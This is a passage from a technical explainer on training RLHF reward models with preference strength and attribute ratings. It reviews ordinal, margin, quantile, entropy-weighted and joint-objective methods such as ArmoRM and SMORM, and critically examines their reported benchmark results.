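Meta later dropped the margin, reporting in its 2024 paper on Llama 3 that the margin helped less as the amount of preference data grew. This may be because a large dataset already contains enough similar pairs, with enough disagreement in their labels, to show which preferences are strong.

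### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

All three modified losses need numbers that a developer picks by hand. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinal regression, an established statistical method for ordered categories, to learn them from the data. This method assumes that an annotator perceives the reward gap with random error and reports the grade whose interval contains the perceived gap. Training adjusts the boundaries between intervals, called thresholds, together with the reward model.

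HelpSteer2's seven grades, with 0 counted as a tie, need six thresholds. In the symmetric version, three positive thresholds t₁ < t₂ < t₃ have mirror images below zero. A perceived gap between −t₁ and t₁ is a tie, one between t₁ and t₂ is "slightly better", one between t₂ and t₃ is "better", and anything above t₃ is "much better". For the upper two grades, this gives

P("better") = σ(t₃ − d) − σ(t₂ − d)

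P("much better") = σ(d − t₃).

The loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the grade the annotator chose. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the reward gap is 1. The model then gives "much better" a probability of 12%, "better" 26%, "slightly better" 24% and a tie 20%. The remaining 18% goes to grades that prefer the other response.

If the annotator chose "much better", the loss is 2.13, the same as with a margin of 3. For the top grade, the ordinal loss is a margin loss with a learned margin. The lower grades behave differently because their intervals also have an upper end. The loss for a "slightly better" pair is lowest at a gap of 1, halfway between the interval's ends at 0.5 and 1.5, so training narrows any larger gap, whereas a margin loss would keep widening it.

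Afsharrad and colleagues also tested an all-threshold loss, which adds up six penalties, one per threshold, instead of modeling the annotator's choice as a probability. Each penalty has the form −log σ(±(d − t)), where d is the reward gap and t is the threshold. The sign is positive if the gap should be above the threshold and negative if it should be below. A gap several grades away from the label is on the wrong side of several thresholds, so the penalties for those thresholds add up.

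### Why the thresholds need a penalty

Scaling up the rewards and thresholds together can lower both ordinal losses. With thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 and a reward gap of 1, the probability of "slightly better" is 24%. Doubling all three numbers raises it to 46%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99%. The ranking and the grades don't change, but the random error stays the same size, so it matters less relative to the larger numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues proved that if every training pair is already inside the correct interval, this scaling can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so no finite solution is optimal.

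They therefore added λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. Without this penalty, the outer thresholds grew throughout training. Values of λ below 0.1 made training unstable, and the best values were between 0.1 and 5. Limiting the thresholds also limits the rewards, because for most grades the difference in reward has to fall between two thresholds. The size of a learned threshold depends partly on λ, which a developer still chooses.

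### How the ordinal losses compare with the simpler ones

The experiments covered three backbones with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each trained separately on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. This table averages the accuracies over those six combinations:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordinal likelihood, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% |
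| Ordinal likelihood, asymmetric | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| All-threshold | 75.3% | 60.7% |

The symmetric likelihood loss had the best average on both benchmarks and was the best method in 7 of the 12 comparisons. It beat the asymmetric version in 10 of the 12. This is plausible because the order in which an annotator sees the responses is mostly arbitrary, and the asymmetric version's six free thresholds give the model more opportunity to fit noise.

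Its lead over the best simpler loss is 1.7 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on RM-Bench. Both figures come from a single training run per combination, and another experiment in the paper suggests that runs can vary by more than this. Afsharrad and colleagues moved some or all of the HelpSteer2 training labels up or down one grade at random and retrained the symmetric model. RewardBench accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.8% with three quarters of them changed, and 84.6% with all of them changed.

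The same experiment casts doubt on how much the exact grade contributes. Moving a label by one grade blurs the distinction between neighbouring grades and can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it never reverses the winner. These changes did not lower accuracy on RewardBench. Replacing half of the labels with random ones, which often reverses the winner, reduced accuracy to 75.7%.

Strength labels also did little to stop the models from favouring elaborate responses. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, models trained with the margin, scaled, soft-label and symmetric ordinal losses had average accuracies between 34% and 39%, well below chance.

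The main comparison omits plain Bradley-Terry, so it can't show how much strength labels add to labels that record only the preferred response. A separate test with one backbone trained on HelpSteer2 did include the plain loss. The plain model misranked 433 RewardBench pairs, compared with 282 for the symmetric ordinal model. In the pairs each model misranked, the plain model scored the worse response higher by an average of 3.83 reward points, and the ordinal model by 0.50.

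The average errors of 0.50 and 3.83 are hard to compare because the two models' rewards are on different scales. The penalty keeps the ordinal model's rewards small, but nothing in the plain loss does the same for the plain model. Dividing all of the plain model's rewards by ten would shrink its average error to 0.38 without changing a single ranking. The drop in the number of errors doesn't depend on scale, but it may partly reflect extra data. An ordinal model can learn from pairs scored 0, which the plain loss can't use because they have no winner, and the training set of 8,677 pairs appears to include them.

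### Predicting the grade itself

An ordinal model predicts a grade as well as a winner. On HelpSteer3 validation pairs, the symmetric model by Afsharrad and colleagues predicted the exact grade about 55% of the time and came within one grade about 85% of the time. The 55% is stronger evidence that the model learned something about strength, because a model that always predicted "better" for the response it preferred would be within one grade on every pair where it predicted the right winner.

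The ordinal model was less accurate on HelpSteer2's 448 test pairs, predicting the exact grade for 29.7% of them and coming within one grade for 72.5%. Judging by the dataset's overall distribution, always answering "tie" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 55% of the time. The model therefore beats a constant answer, though not by much on exact grades.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether thresholds could be added after training. They froze the rewards of trained margin, scaled and soft-label models and fitted thresholds to the reward gaps. These models came within one grade on only 37–49% of the test pairs, and the researchers concluded that rewards and thresholds must be learned together. But always answering "tie" would beat all three models. This suggests a fault in how the thresholds were fitted, so ordinary reward gaps may still contain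 useful information about strength.

### The objection that strength labels are arbitrary codes

The numbers 1, 2 and 3 put the grades in order, but they don't establish that the steps between them are equal or that "much better" should get three times the weight of "slightly better", and neither do the written definitions. HelpSteer2's guidelines called for "much better" when one answer was correct and the other wrong, but also when the answers had major differences in formatting. Changing the codes to 1, 2 and 10 would produce a different model under the margin and scaled losses. Soft labels have the same problem, because someone has to choose a probability for each grade.

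Ordinal regression avoids the spacing problem because it uses only the order of the grades. It gives the same result whether the codes are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 10, and it estimates the relative widths of the intervals from the data.

The model doesn't address the complaint that people use the grades differently, because it has one set of thresholds for all annotators and prompts. If HelpSteer3's two contractors did train their annotators differently, shared thresholds would fit neither group well. The experiment with shifted labels doesn't test this, because it moved each label in a random direction. A better test would raise all the strengths given by one group of annotators and leave the rest unchanged.

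Some evidence suggests that the grades carry information. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) held out one HelpSteer3 annotator at a time and looked at pairs on which the remaining annotators agreed about the winner. The held-out annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time when their preferences were slight and 100% of the time when they were stronger.

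However, filtering could have produced the 100% agreement. HelpSteer2-Preference limits the spread of scores to 2 points, so a score of 2 and an opposing score of −1 can't appear in the same pair. If HelpSteer3 used the same rule, perfect agreement on stronger preferences was guaranteed. Khorasani and colleagues also note that the result doesn't show that the grades are equally spaced.

### Comparing one preference with another

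Another way to avoid arbitrary codes is to ask annotators which of two preferences is stronger. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, argue that people make such comparisons more consistently than they assign numbers. An annotator might see that A beat B on one prompt and C beat D on another, and judge that A's lead was larger. The current reward gap of the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger pair:

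L = −log σ(d_strong − d_weak).

Training treats d_weak as a fixed number in this formula, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing its ranking of the weaker pair. Such margins are called adaptive because they change as the model learns.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea on DPO policies with 3 billion parameters, so the gaps come from the policy's own probabilities. In one experiment, they derived the comparisons from UltraFeedback's scores. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 preferences, GPT-4.1-mini judged which preference was stronger. UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, compared each policy's responses with those of plain DPO.

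| Version of DPO | RewardBench, score-based | Win rate, score-based | RewardBench, GPT-4.1-mini | Win rate, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75.5% | – | 73.1% | – |
| Margin from score difference | 77.5% | 61.3% | 73.8% | 56.9% |
| Weight from score difference | 77.1% | 53.7% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Comparing preferences | 78.9% | 62.4% | 73.6% | 62.2% |

The gain on RewardBench disappeared when GPT-4.1-mini supplied the comparisons, but the higher win rate remained. Margins produced better policies than weights, whereas weights gave the better reward model in HelpSteer2-Preference. The best loss for benchmark accuracy may therefore differ from the best loss for policy quality. However, UltraRM isn't an independent judge, because it was trained on the same dataset.

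The way the pairs were chosen may also have helped. The researchers drew two preferences at random and trained on the stronger one, so strong preferences were trained on more often, which has an effect similar to the scaled loss. In another version, every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one. Accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs rose to 80.0%, from 71.2% for plain DPO, but the win rate was only 57.8%. This version ranked more weak preferences correctly and fewer strong ones.

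### Margins that depend on the prompt or the model

The same difference in quality can be easy to see on one prompt and hard to see on another. Khorasani and colleagues therefore combine a strength margin m with a learned scale q for each prompt, using the loss −log σ((d − m)/q). A larger q makes the loss less sensitive to gaps near the margin. All but one of HelpSteer2's 6,765 training prompts have only one pair of responses, which is too little data to fit q separately for each prompt. They instead trained a small network to predict q from features of the prompt, and kept its output between 0.5 and 2.

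One experiment compared variants of DPO trained on HelpSteer3 with plain DPO on 800 prompts, using a separate reward model as the judge. With only a strength margin added, the 1-billion-parameter policy won 50.6% of comparisons and the 8-billion-parameter policy won 54.8%. Only the larger policy's result was clearly above 50%.

The full method won 65.3% with the larger policy, but it also divides each response's score by its length and uses a learned scale. Without the learned scale, but with the length adjustment and strength margins, it won 56.6%. SimPO, which adjusts for length but ignores preference strength, won 58.9%. Most of the improvement from 50% to 65.3% therefore seems to come from the length adjustment and the learned scale, and there is little sign that the strength labels contribute much.

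A margin can also come from the model's own probabilities, with no strength label at all. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, trained reward models for role-playing conversations, where annotators find it hard to judge quality. Their margin measures how much more probable the preferred response is than the rejected one, according to the language model inside the reward model:

m = (language-modelling loss of the rejected response) − (language-modelling loss of the preferred response).

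If the language model assigns the rejected response a higher probability, the margin is negative and the pair has less influence on training. This helps if the preference label is wrong, but it also reduces the influence of correct labels that the model has not yet learned. The language-modelling loss adds up over all the words in a response, so the margin tends to be larger when the rejected response is longer.

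Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over plain Bradley-Terry in ranking preferences. That figure is for the whole method, which also added training data from a pool of 20,000 unlabelled samples, so we can't tell from it how much the margin contributed.

### Predicting a range of ratings

The methods so far give each response a single reward. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The probability that the preferred response wins is the probability that its rating is higher than the other's:

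P(win) = Σₛ P(preferred response gets s) × P(rejected response gets less than s).

On a scale from 1 to 3, suppose the preferred response has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the three ratings, and the rejected response has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The preferred response gets the higher rating with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63, so the loss is −log 0.63, or 0.46. The loss also counts equal ratings, which have a probability of 0.26, as a failure. Training therefore moves the preferred response towards the top of the scale and the rejected one towards the bottom, even if they are close in quality. The scale limits how far apart the two can get, but a winner label doesn't show where on the scale either response belongs.

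The researchers supplied that information by adding labels of good, normal or bad to individual responses. An extra training method then concentrates each response's probability on the ratings that match its label.

The best model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 74.2% across four benchmarks without the quality labels. GPT-4o scored 71.3%, and a Bradley-Terry model with 27 billion parameters scored 68.6%. Those models differ in backbone and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting a range of ratings.

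The effect of the quality labels is easier to see, because the researchers trained models of four sizes with and without them. The labels changed the four-benchmark average by between −0.3 and +0.7 points. With the labels, RewardBench scores fell by 0.2 to 2.4 points at every size, while the average of the other three benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points.

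## Predicting attribute ratings and combining them into one reward

A reward model can be trained on attribute ratings without labels for which of two responses is better. NVIDIA's first HelpSteer2 models, trained this way, predicted all five ratings of a response, and a weighted sum of these predictions gave a single reward.

### One output per attribute

The backbone turns the prompt and response into a vector h. Each attribute k has its own weights w_k and offset b_k in the head, and the predicted rating is

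r_k = w_k · h + b_k.

Training minimises the squared errors, added up over the attributes:

L = Σₖ (r_k − y_k)²,

where y_k is the annotators' rating. If a response has ratings of 4 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity, and the model predicts 3 and 2.5, these two attributes add 1 and 0.25 to the loss. All five errors affect the backbone, so its vectors have to carry information about every attribute.

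Ranking responses or training a policy requires a single number, R = Σₖ c_k r_k, where r_k is the predicted rating for attribute k and c_k is a weight that someone has to choose. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues used weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence, and left out complexity and verbosity. They found that these weights best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench prompts.

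A small change in one weight can reverse a ranking. The table shows two invented responses scored with the HelpSteer2 weights, first with a verbosity weight of 0 and then with −0.1.

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Verbosity | Reward, verbosity ignored | Reward, verbosity at −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 6.38 | 6.28 |
| Long | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 6.56 | 6.26 |

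With the same predicted ratings, the long response gets a higher reward than the other response when verbosity has zero weight and a lower one when the weight is below −0.09. The ratings don't show which side of that threshold is right.

With fixed weights c_k, the five outputs also reduce to a single linear head, because the reward equals (Σₖ c_k w_k) · h plus a constant. The model therefore can't express any ranking that a single-output model with the same backbone couldn't. If attribute ratings help, they do so by training the backbone better or by leading to a better direction for the head.

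### Five attributes, one attribute or winners

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained regression and Bradley-Terry models from the same Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using HelpSteer2's prompts and responses. These are the RewardBench accuracies, in per cent:

| Training target | Overall | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
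| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Winners, plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |

Both regression models scored higher than the model trained with the plain loss, partly because they use information about how much better one response is than the other. The scaled loss, which also uses this preference strength, reached 92.7, almost the same as helpfulness regression. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded.

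The two kinds of model also weren't trained on exactly the same data. Regression can use every rated response, about 20,300 in the training set. The Bradley-Terry models used 6,766 pairs, or about 13,500 responses, because the researchers had dropped pairs without a clear winner. The regression models trained for two epochs and the Bradley-Terry models for only one, because a second epoch made the Bradley-Terry models overfit.

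Training on four more attributes lowered the overall score by 0.6 points, even though Wang and colleagues chose the attribute weights using the test itself. They tried every combination of weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million in all, and kept the one with the best RewardBench score, so a poor choice of weights can't explain the drop. One combination gave helpfulness a weight of 1 and the other attributes 0, which means the five-attribute model's helpfulness output alone scored no higher than 92.4.

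One plausible reason is that the other ratings add little useful information for ranking. Correctness nearly duplicates helpfulness in this dataset. Verbosity is almost unrelated to helpfulness, so predicting it takes up part of the backbone's training without showing which response is better. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues had argued that predicting verbosity would help a model distinguish length from quality. The five-attribute model did score 1.3 points higher on harder chat, but 2.2 points lower on ordinary chat.

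The difference may also be due to chance. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so 0.6 points is about 18 pairs if all pairs count equally. At an accuracy of 93%, the standard error from the choice of test pairs is about half a point. Comparing models on the same pairs removes some of that error, but each result comes from one selected training run, and results also vary between runs. The safest reading is that five attributes gave no measurable benefit over one in overall accuracy.

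Regression has a practical advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. Its predictions stay close to the annotators' scale, so a developer can discard every response predicted to score below 3. By contrast, the rewards from the best Bradley-Terry model in the same paper ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and a response with a reward of about −15 had an even chance of being the preferred one.

### Starting Bradley-Terry training from a regression model

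Wang and colleagues also trained the two kinds of model in sequence. They took the helpfulness regression model, with its backbone and head already trained, and continued with a Bradley-Terry loss on the human comparisons. (Training on both losses at the same time is a different method.)

| Loss | Starting from Llama | Starting from helpfulness regression |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
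| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Scaled, then ExPO | – | 94.1 |

The second column is higher throughout, but the regression model already scored 93.0 before any training on comparisons. From there, the plain loss lowered the score slightly, the margin loss left it unchanged, and the scaled loss raised it by 0.7 points.

Extra training doesn't seem to explain the 0.7 points. When the researchers replaced the human comparisons with pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings, the model trained with the scaled loss scored only 92.9. This fits the earlier finding that annotators often preferred one of two responses they had rated equally. Policies trained with DPO also did worse with the derived pairs, scoring 47.7 on Arena Hard compared with 52.8 for human comparisons.

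The order of training also matters. Starting from the scaled Bradley-Terry model and then training on helpfulness ratings gave 92.2, worse than regression alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that a Bradley-Terry model's large negative rewards cause huge squared errors at first, because the ratings run only from 0 to 4. Fitting a new head before training the backbone might avoid this.

ExPO, short for model extrapolation, needs no further training. It takes the change in the model's parameters between two stages and extends it:

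θ_new = θ_regression + 1.52 × (θ_scaled − θ_regression).

A factor of 1 would return the scaled model, so 1.52 goes about 50% further in the same direction. The researchers chose this factor after searching 28. If they compared the factors on RewardBench, as they did with other settings, the extra 0.4 points could easily come from picking the factor that happened to score highest by chance.

Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how noisy the score is. When they removed 42 prompts (about 0.4% of the dataset) that shared a run of seven words with RewardBench prompts and retrained, the score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. Many of the shared runs were stock openings such as "I want you to act as", so memorisation probably explains little of the drop. Apparently, a trivial change in the data can shift the score by as much as ExPO raised it.

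Label quality had a larger effect than combining the two formats. Keeping pairs that the annotators disagreed widely on reduced the score from 93.7 to 92.7, and averaging all annotations instead of the closest three reduced it to 92.3.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights count safety equally for a maths question and a request for dangerous information, although it matters far more for the second. Wang, Xiong and colleagues let the weights vary with the prompt in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). Their model, ArmoRM, has 8 billion parameters and 19 attribute outputs, and they built it in three steps.

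In the first step, regression, the researchers froze the backbone of an existing Bradley-Terry reward model and trained only the 19 linear outputs. The ratings came from eight datasets, including HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and were rescaled from 0 to 1. Each response has ratings for only some attributes, and the loss skips the missing ones. Similar attributes from different datasets kept separate outputs because different judges had rated them under different instructions.

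The second step corrects for length. Most of the predicted attributes rose with predicted verbosity, so any sum with positive weights would favour long answers. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity prediction from each attribute:

r′_k = r_k − λ_k r_verbosity.

They chose each λ_k so that the corrected attribute had zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. For ordinary correlation, λ_k would be the covariance of the attribute with verbosity, divided by the variance of verbosity. The correction also removes any credit that longer answers deserve for being more complete. Zero correlation on UltraFeedback doesn't guarantee zero correlation on the responses of a policy in training.

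The third step trains a gating network, a small neural network that reads the backbone's vector for the prompt alone. It gives each attribute a weight g_k(x) of at least 0, and the weights add up to 1. The reward is R = Σₖ g_k(x) r′_k. With the backbone and attribute outputs frozen, the gating network learns from winners through the loss

L = −log σ(β(R⁺ − R⁻)).

Because the rewards are so close together, their difference is multiplied by a factor β, which starts at 100 and is also learned. A gap of 0.02 would mean a 50.5% chance of winning without β, and means an 88% chance when β is 100.

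ArmoRM averaged 90.8% on RewardBench's four main categories, compared with 84.7% for the model that supplied its backbone. It scored 11.7 points higher than that model on harder chat and 10.9 points higher on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on ordinary chat. ArmoRM performed nearly as well as a HelpSteer2 regression model with 340 billion parameters.

These gains came from making better use of vectors that a Bradley-Terry model had already learned, because the backbone never changed. But the experiment doesn't show whether they came from the attribute ratings, the length correction, the gating network or the additional data. ArmoRM used more than half a million rated examples to train its outputs and about a million preference pairs to train its gating network, including 80,000 pairs from a dataset of marked mathematical solutions. A fairer baseline would freeze the same backbone and use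 the same million pairs to train a single output, with a direction that is either fixed or dependent on the prompt.

### Predicting a distribution for each attribute

A model trained with squared error learns to predict the average rating. If half of the annotators would rate a joke 0 and the other half 1, the best prediction is 0.5, the same as for a joke that everyone finds mediocre. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) predicts quantiles instead. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the value that 90% of ratings fall below.

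For a quantile τ, a prediction q and an actual rating y, the loss is

τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

With τ = 0.9, predicting 0.1 too low gives a loss of 0.09, while predicting 0.1 too high gives a loss of only 0.01. Training therefore raises the prediction until only about a tenth of the ratings lie above it. Dorka trained 19 such outputs, with τ from 0.05 to 0.95, for each of ArmoRM's 19 attributes. The training used ArmoRM's backbone, datasets and length correction, but at most 60,000 ratings per attribute. A gating network then takes a weighted average of the attributes at each quantile.

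The quantile model scored 91.2% on RewardBench, against 90.8% for ArmoRM. The two models share most of their design, so the comparison is fairly direct, but a difference of 0.4 points from one run is weak evidence. Dorka's results table makes the gain over the original Bradley-Terry model look larger than it is. The 83.6% listed for that model includes a fifth category that the scores for ArmoRM and the quantile model leave out. On the same four categories, it averaged 84.7%.

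Averaging quantiles can also hide the disagreement that the method is meant to preserve. Suppose one attribute is certain to be 0.2, another is certain to be 0.8, and both have equal weight. Every quantile of the average is then 0.5, whereas a mixture of the two distributions would have half its probability at 0.2 and half at 0.8. Disagreement within a single attribute can survive the averaging, but most of the training responses have only one rating per attribute. The model therefore has to infer the spread from different responses with similar vectors, and some of that spread may be real differences in quality that the backbone misses.

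A distribution also lets developers penalise risk. Dorka trained one policy on the average predicted reward and another on the average of −e^(−λr), which weights low rewards heavily. With λ = 5, a response certain to score 0.5 gets −0.08, while one equally likely to score 0.1 or 0.9 gets −0.31, even though both average 0.5. The second policy's rewards were higher at the low quantiles and about the same on average. However, the reward model that trained the policies also supplied these measurements, so they show that the policy optimised its training objective but don't establish whether people would find fewer bad responses.

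### Giving less weight to high-entropy ratings

A gating network needs its own preference data, and a benchmark used to search for weights can no longer serve as an independent test. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates fixed weights from the ratings themselves. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the responses in about 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination and protecting privacy. An 8-billion-parameter model then learned to predict the ten ratings.

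The weights depend on entropy, a measure of how evenly a rule's ratings spread over the scale:

H_k = −Σₛ p_k(s) log p_k(s),

where p_k(s) is the share of responses that get score s. Each rule's weight is proportional to e^(−H_k/2). If one rule gives 90% of responses the same score and the rest another score, its entropy is 0.33. A rule that spreads its ratings evenly over five scores has an entropy of 1.61. With only these two rules, the weights would be 66% and 34%.

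Li and colleagues chose this formula because rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the response that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another, though each figure comes from only ten rules.

| Way of combining the ten outputs | RewardBench safety accuracy |
|---|---|
| One rule at random | 76.4% |
| Random weights | 84.2% |
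| Equal weights | 85.5% |
| Gating network | 86.0% |
| Entropy weights | 88.5% |

This table also includes a comparison missing from the ArmoRM experiments, between a gating network and equal weights on the same fixed attribute outputs. The gating network scored only half a point higher, perhaps because the ten safety rules all concern the same kind of prompt. A Bradley-Terry model with the same starting weights scored 82.7%, but it was trained on human choices, while the ten outputs were trained on a much larger model's ratings.

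Most of the improvement over equal weights came from one group of questions that a model should refuse to answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a second backbone, entropy weights scored 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%. The largest gain was on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where accuracy rose from 42.0% to 68.8%. Random weights also beat equal weights with this backbone, scoring 80.6%, so equal weighting was a weak baseline.

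Li and colleagues support the formula with a theorem that if a rule has maximum entropy, Bradley-Terry training would leave its weight near zero. But in the theorem, "maximum entropy" means that the rule doesn't rate better responses above worse ones, which is a different property. A rule that gives every good response 1 and every bad response 0 is always right, yet it has the highest possible entropy for two scores when half of the responses are good. A rule that gives every response the same score has the lowest entropy and gets the largest weight, but this is harmless because it adds the same amount to every reward and changes no ranking.

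Low entropy may be a useful sign for safety rules because most responses obey most rules, so a rare low score points to a violation. This reasoning doesn't carry over to general attributes. In HelpSteer2, coherence ratings cluster near the top of the scale while helpfulness ratings are spread out, so the formula would probably give coherence more weight, although helpfulness is closer to what a reward should measure.

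### Does a correctness output measure correctness?

ArmoRM is meant to let people see why a response scored well. That works only if each output measures the attribute it is named after. A valid correctness output should agree with independent judgements of correctness, and it shouldn't change when only the response's length changes. Low error on held-out ratings doesn't show that the output is valid, because a halo effect in the ratings would let a model predict correctness ratings by predicting how much annotators liked the answer.

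Liu and colleagues tested this on the regression model with 340 billion parameters. RM-Bench has short and long versions of both good and bad responses, so they could check whether the correctness output followed the content and the verbosity output followed the length. The outputs separated the two fairly well in simpler cases, and the model was better at recognising harmful content. In mathematics and programming, where a bad response may differ by one small error, the correctness output often didn't distinguish good responses from bad ones. This may be partly because the model couldn't find the error, in which case it couldn't lower the response's correctness score, however well its outputs were separated.

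Correlations between outputs are harder to interpret. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) reports that helpfulness and verbosity have a correlation of 0.256 in the original HelpSteer ratings, but a slightly negative one in ArmoRM's scores for another model's responses. The verbosity output is evidently not a copy of the helpfulness output. But the two correlations were measured on different responses, so the difference could come from the responses rather than from how ArmoRM scores them.

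High correlations don't prove a halo effect either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, notes that raw correlations between traits mostly reflect writers who are good at several things. Even after a statistical correction for this, estimates of the halo effect for the same human raters depended on the calibration, ranging from 0.00 to 0.26 under one and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

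In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared the internal directions associated with helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity with one another, first within ArmoRM and then within a single-score model of the same size. The cosines (1 means identical directions) ranged from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM and from 0.53 to 0.92 in the single-score model, so some of ArmoRM's attributes overlap heavily and others much less. The components ArmoRM relied on also varied more between attributes, which Nadaf explains by its multi-attribute design. That explanation is doubtful, because ArmoRM's backbone came from a single-score model and stayed frozen. In a few test pairs, a component's measured contribution also did not predict how much the reward changed when he altered that component.

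Predicted attributes can be checked more directly against independent labels. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) had experts judge whether questions about research papers showed effort, cited evidence and were grounded in the paper. They then trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each quality on a frozen language model, instead of using regression. On held-out questions, the classifiers agreed with the experts 70%, 76% and 70% of the time. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often the experts answered "no" on those questions. In a related evaluation of questions from people and three language models, always answering "no" would have matched the experts about 71%, 82% and 71% of the time, weighting the four sources equally. The test also didn't check whether the effort classifier responds to effort rather than, say, evidence.

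Rewriting responses could test that kind of separation. In *RATE* (2024), a language model rewrites a response to change one attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites cancels side effects of rewriting, such as a more polished style. Reward models looked much less sensitive to length under this method than when long responses were simply compared with short ones, presumably because longer responses often differ in other ways too. The experiments covered overall rewards, including those of the model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone. Using the same rewrites to test separate attribute outputs would show whether lengthening an answer without changing its content raises the verbosity score and leaves the correctness score unchanged.

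## Training one model on winners and attribute ratings together

ArmoRM's backbone was frozen during training on ratings, so the ratings couldn't change how it represented a response. Wang and colleagues trained the whole network, first on ratings and then on comparisons. SMORM (Joint Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model), which Zhang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, trains on both at once.

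### One backbone with two kinds of head

In SMORM, a winner head with weights w_S turns the backbone's vector h into a reward, r_S = w_S · h. Attribute heads predict the ratings from the same vector, r_k = w_k · h. Training minimises a Bradley-Terry loss plus a squared error:

L = −log σ(w_S · (h⁺ − h⁻)) + λ Σₖ (w_k · h − y_k)².

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the vectors of the preferred and rejected responses, y_k is the annotators' rating for attribute k, and λ is the weight of the ratings, normally 1. Zhang and colleagues average the first term over a set of pairs and the second over a set of rated responses. The two sets can contain entirely different text because no response needs both kinds of label, so a developer can combine a large, cheap collection of pairs with HelpSteer2's 20,000 rated responses.

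After training, the reward can be the winner head's score, the mean of the attribute predictions, or the average of those two. Each option needs only one pass through the backbone, while two separate models would need two. The three rewards can rank responses differently, as these invented scores show.

| Response | Winner head | Attribute mean | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
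| B | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

The winner head and the average both rank A higher, while the attribute mean ranks B higher. The average depends on the scale of the winner head's scores, which is not tied to the rating scale. If those scores were a quarter as large, the winner head would still rank A higher, but the average would be 1.45 for A and 1.55 for B.

Using the mean of HelpSteer2's five attributes as the reward gives verbosity and complexity two fifths of the weight, even though neither measures quality.

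### How a rating changes the winner head's score

The squared error doesn't contain w_S, so a rating never changes the winner head's weights directly. It changes the vector that those weights multiply. For one attribute, the derivative of the squared error with respect to h is 2(w_k · h − y_k) w_k. If training could move h itself by a small step of size η, the winner reward would change by

Δr_S = −2η (w_k · h − y_k)(w_S · w_k).

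Suppose the predicted correctness is 1 point too low, η is 0.1 and w_S · w_k is 0.5. The step then raises the winner reward by 0.1, although nobody has compared this response with another. If w_S · w_k were negative, the same correction would lower the winner reward.

In a real network, training updates the backbone's parameters, so a rating for one response also changes the vectors of similar responses. Ratings can therefore change the winner head's scores on text that nobody rated, so the reward model differs from one trained only on winners, even if the developer ignores the attribute heads after training.

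### A link between the winner reward and the ratings

Zhang and colleagues support the method with two theorems and a lemma. The first theorem connects the attribute mean, r_M, with the winner reward:

r_M ≥ c · r_S − ε.

A response with a high winner reward therefore can't have a very low attribute mean. The formula for c simplifies to the average gap between winners and losers in the attribute mean, divided by their average gap in the winner reward. If those gaps are 0.3 and 0.6, c is 0.5. The theorem assumes that c isn't negative, meaning that the attribute heads already rate winners at least as high as losers on average. The constant ε covers whatever the winner reward can't explain about the ratings.

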